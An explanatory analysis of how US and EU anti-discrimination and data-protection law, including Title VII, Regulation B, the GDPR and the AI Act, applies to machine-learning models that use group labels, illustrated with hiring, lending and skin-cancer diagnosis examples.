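The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that enforces Title VII. Knappenberger reports that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional on June 9, 2026, because they "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making". In the office's view, an employer should only have to show that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Workers would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve the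 employer equally well.

The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, as Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency has already withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*.

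These measures direct federal agencies but don't amend Title VII, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims in court. But the measures do change employers' incentives, because a group-blind model with a large gap now carries less risk of federal enforcement than a group-conditioned model that closes the gap.

### Sensitive data and sex-based pricing in the EU

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Lohaus and colleagues note that EU law gives organisations more freedom than US law to correct indirect discrimination. But a statistically accurate link between group membership and outcome doesn't always justify using group membership.

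A 2004 EU directive required equal insurance premiums and benefits for women and men, but let countries make an exception where reliable data showed that sex was a decisive risk factor. For example, an insurer could charge women less for life insurance because they live longer on average. In the *Test-Achats* case of March 2011, the Court of Justice of the EU struck down the exception with effect from December 21, 2012, because it had no time limit and so conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment. An insurer's model that uses sex as an input may therefore be unlawful if the input changes what an individual pays, even if it makes the model's risk predictions more accurate.

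Data protection law adds a separate obstacle. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age aren't special categories. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and these can't be based on special-category data without the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

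Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act made an exception that allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special-category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They also had to limit access to the special-category data, avoid sharing it with other parties, and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

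This permission suits balanced training and erasure, which need group labels only while a developer builds and tests a model. It suits a gated model poorly. Article 10 covers data for training, validation and testing, but a gated model needs a group label for every new person. The permission was for the provider that develops a system, but the label would usually come from the employer or bank that uses it. The duty to delete the data also makes little sense if the system needs them for as long as it operates.

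A developer could argue that the group input is itself the bias correction, but would still have to meet the test of strict necessity. On BIOS, gating hardly improved on balanced training alone, so it would be difficult to show that a recruitment model needs the label for each prediction.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. This would weaken the second reason, but the purpose would still be to detect and correct bias, so reading the proposal as general permission to use race as an input would be risky.

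### Hiring

Suppose a US hospital wants a tool that finds surgeons from their biographies. The gated model carries the most legal risk, because it can give a woman and a man with the same biography different scores. It also has little advantage over balanced training alone, which narrows the gap on BIOS almost as much.

Soft averaging with equal weights is easier to defend legally because the model treats everyone the same way and doesn't need to know anyone's gender. Weights tuned separately for each group would bring back the problem.

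The hospital can probably still use gender to audit the tool. Kroll and colleagues observe that the court in *Ricci* showed no concern about using race to check whether an exam worked equally well for every group. The hospital would be in a much weaker legal position if it changed the results of a completed selection round because the audit revealed a gap.

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment tools as high-risk systems. A developer could process data on ethnicity to test and correct such a tool if it met the Act's conditions. An employer that wanted to use ethnicity to score each applicant would also need an exception under the GDPR. Consent is a doubtful basis, because applicants may not feel free to refuse a potential employer.

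### Lending

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The detailed rules are in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, where *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* prohibits lenders from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. A gated model with an encoder for each race or sex would plainly violate this rule.

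A lender may, however, use age as a predictor in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as the system treats applicants aged 62 or older at least as favourably as younger ones. If the system gives points for age, the oldest group must receive at least as many as the most favoured younger group. The invented scores below show how this works.

| Age | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 10 points | 10 points |
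| 30 to 61 | 25 points | 25 points |
| 62 or older | 25 points | 20 points |
| Allowed? | Yes | No |

System B favours older applicants over people in their twenties, but this isn't enough, because those aged 30 to 61 receive more points.

Regulation B covers a simple group-conditioned design, the age-split scorecard. A lender may use one scorecard for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else, each with the features that best predict repayment in that age range. Because the second card covers a wide range of ages, the CFPB doesn't treat this system as scoring age. If the lender gives older applicants a card with a narrower age range, the system does score age, and the lender must ensure that their age doesn't count against them as a class.

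The same logic would presumably apply to a gated model with age groups. Two encoders, one for people under 30 and one for everyone else, resemble the permitted scorecards. A lender that used a separate encoder for people over 62 would have to prove that the encoder doesn't disadvantage them. It could begin by rerunning older applicants' data with a younger group's label and comparing the scores, as in the fair-use test of Suriyakumar and colleagues.

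Lenders have less freedom to use age when a person makes the decision than when a scoring system does. A loan officer can't reject someone for being 60, but may consider whether the applicant's income will last until the loan is repaid, given the time left before retirement.

#### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

In April 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test", the credit rules' version of disparate impact. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026) argues that the act's text contains no language about effects. Earlier regulators had relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, which said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act allows disparate-impact claims, but in 2015 it accepted them under the Fair Housing Act, which also applies to home loans.

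The amended rule still prohibits neutral-looking criteria that serve as proxies if a lender designs or applies them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. Because the rule covers "advantaging", a lender that used a training-only method to make a group-blind model approve more women might be accused of intentionally using proxies in women's favour, especially if the model rewarded irrelevant features such as hair length.

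The CFPB also narrowed an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people who would otherwise have trouble getting credit. Under the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders can no longer require participants to share a race, color, national origin or sex. This removes one of the few ways a lender could openly consider race.

The changes took effect on July 21, 2026, and two lawsuits challenge them. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs in the first, filed in May, didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that the parties will submit written arguments until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Lenders have to follow the amended rule unless a court sets it aside.

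In the EU, the AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The *Test-Achats* ruling concerned only insurance, but EU law also prohibits sex discrimination in access to services. A lender would therefore struggle to justify using sex as an input merely because it improves predictions.

### Skin-cancer diagnosis

A hospital has a better case for conditioning on group, because sex and skin type are related to the risk of skin cancer. Two patients who differ in sex or skin type may not be "similarly situated", even if a group-blind model gives them the same score.

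In May 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule required hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. It didn't ban such inputs outright. A separate rule required transplant hospitals to stop using race in kidney estimates, but it applied only to that type of calculation.

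Executive Order 14281 also directs health agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. An explicit race input could still attract attention as disparate treatment, because the Justice Department takes the view that using race needs an exceptionally strong justification. A hospital would therefore be wise to use skin type, which is closer to the medical cause, instead of a patient's recorded race. It should also compare the model with a group-blind version for each group, because an attribute can be relevant to diagnosis without its use benefiting every group.

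FairMoE, the skin-image model with an expert for each group, doesn't need a group label at prediction time. But its router may infer the group from the photograph, so by Lohaus and colleagues' argument, the lack of a label wouldn't settle the legal question by itself. A stronger defence is that what the router infers is medically relevant.

The EU's GDPR has an exception for processing that is necessary for medical diagnosis under professional secrecy. A hospital may therefore be able to use ethnicity or health data in each prediction without relying on the AI Act's permission to correct bias. It would still have to show that the diagnosis requires the information, which is easier for a patient's skin type than for an ethnic category that only roughly indicates it.
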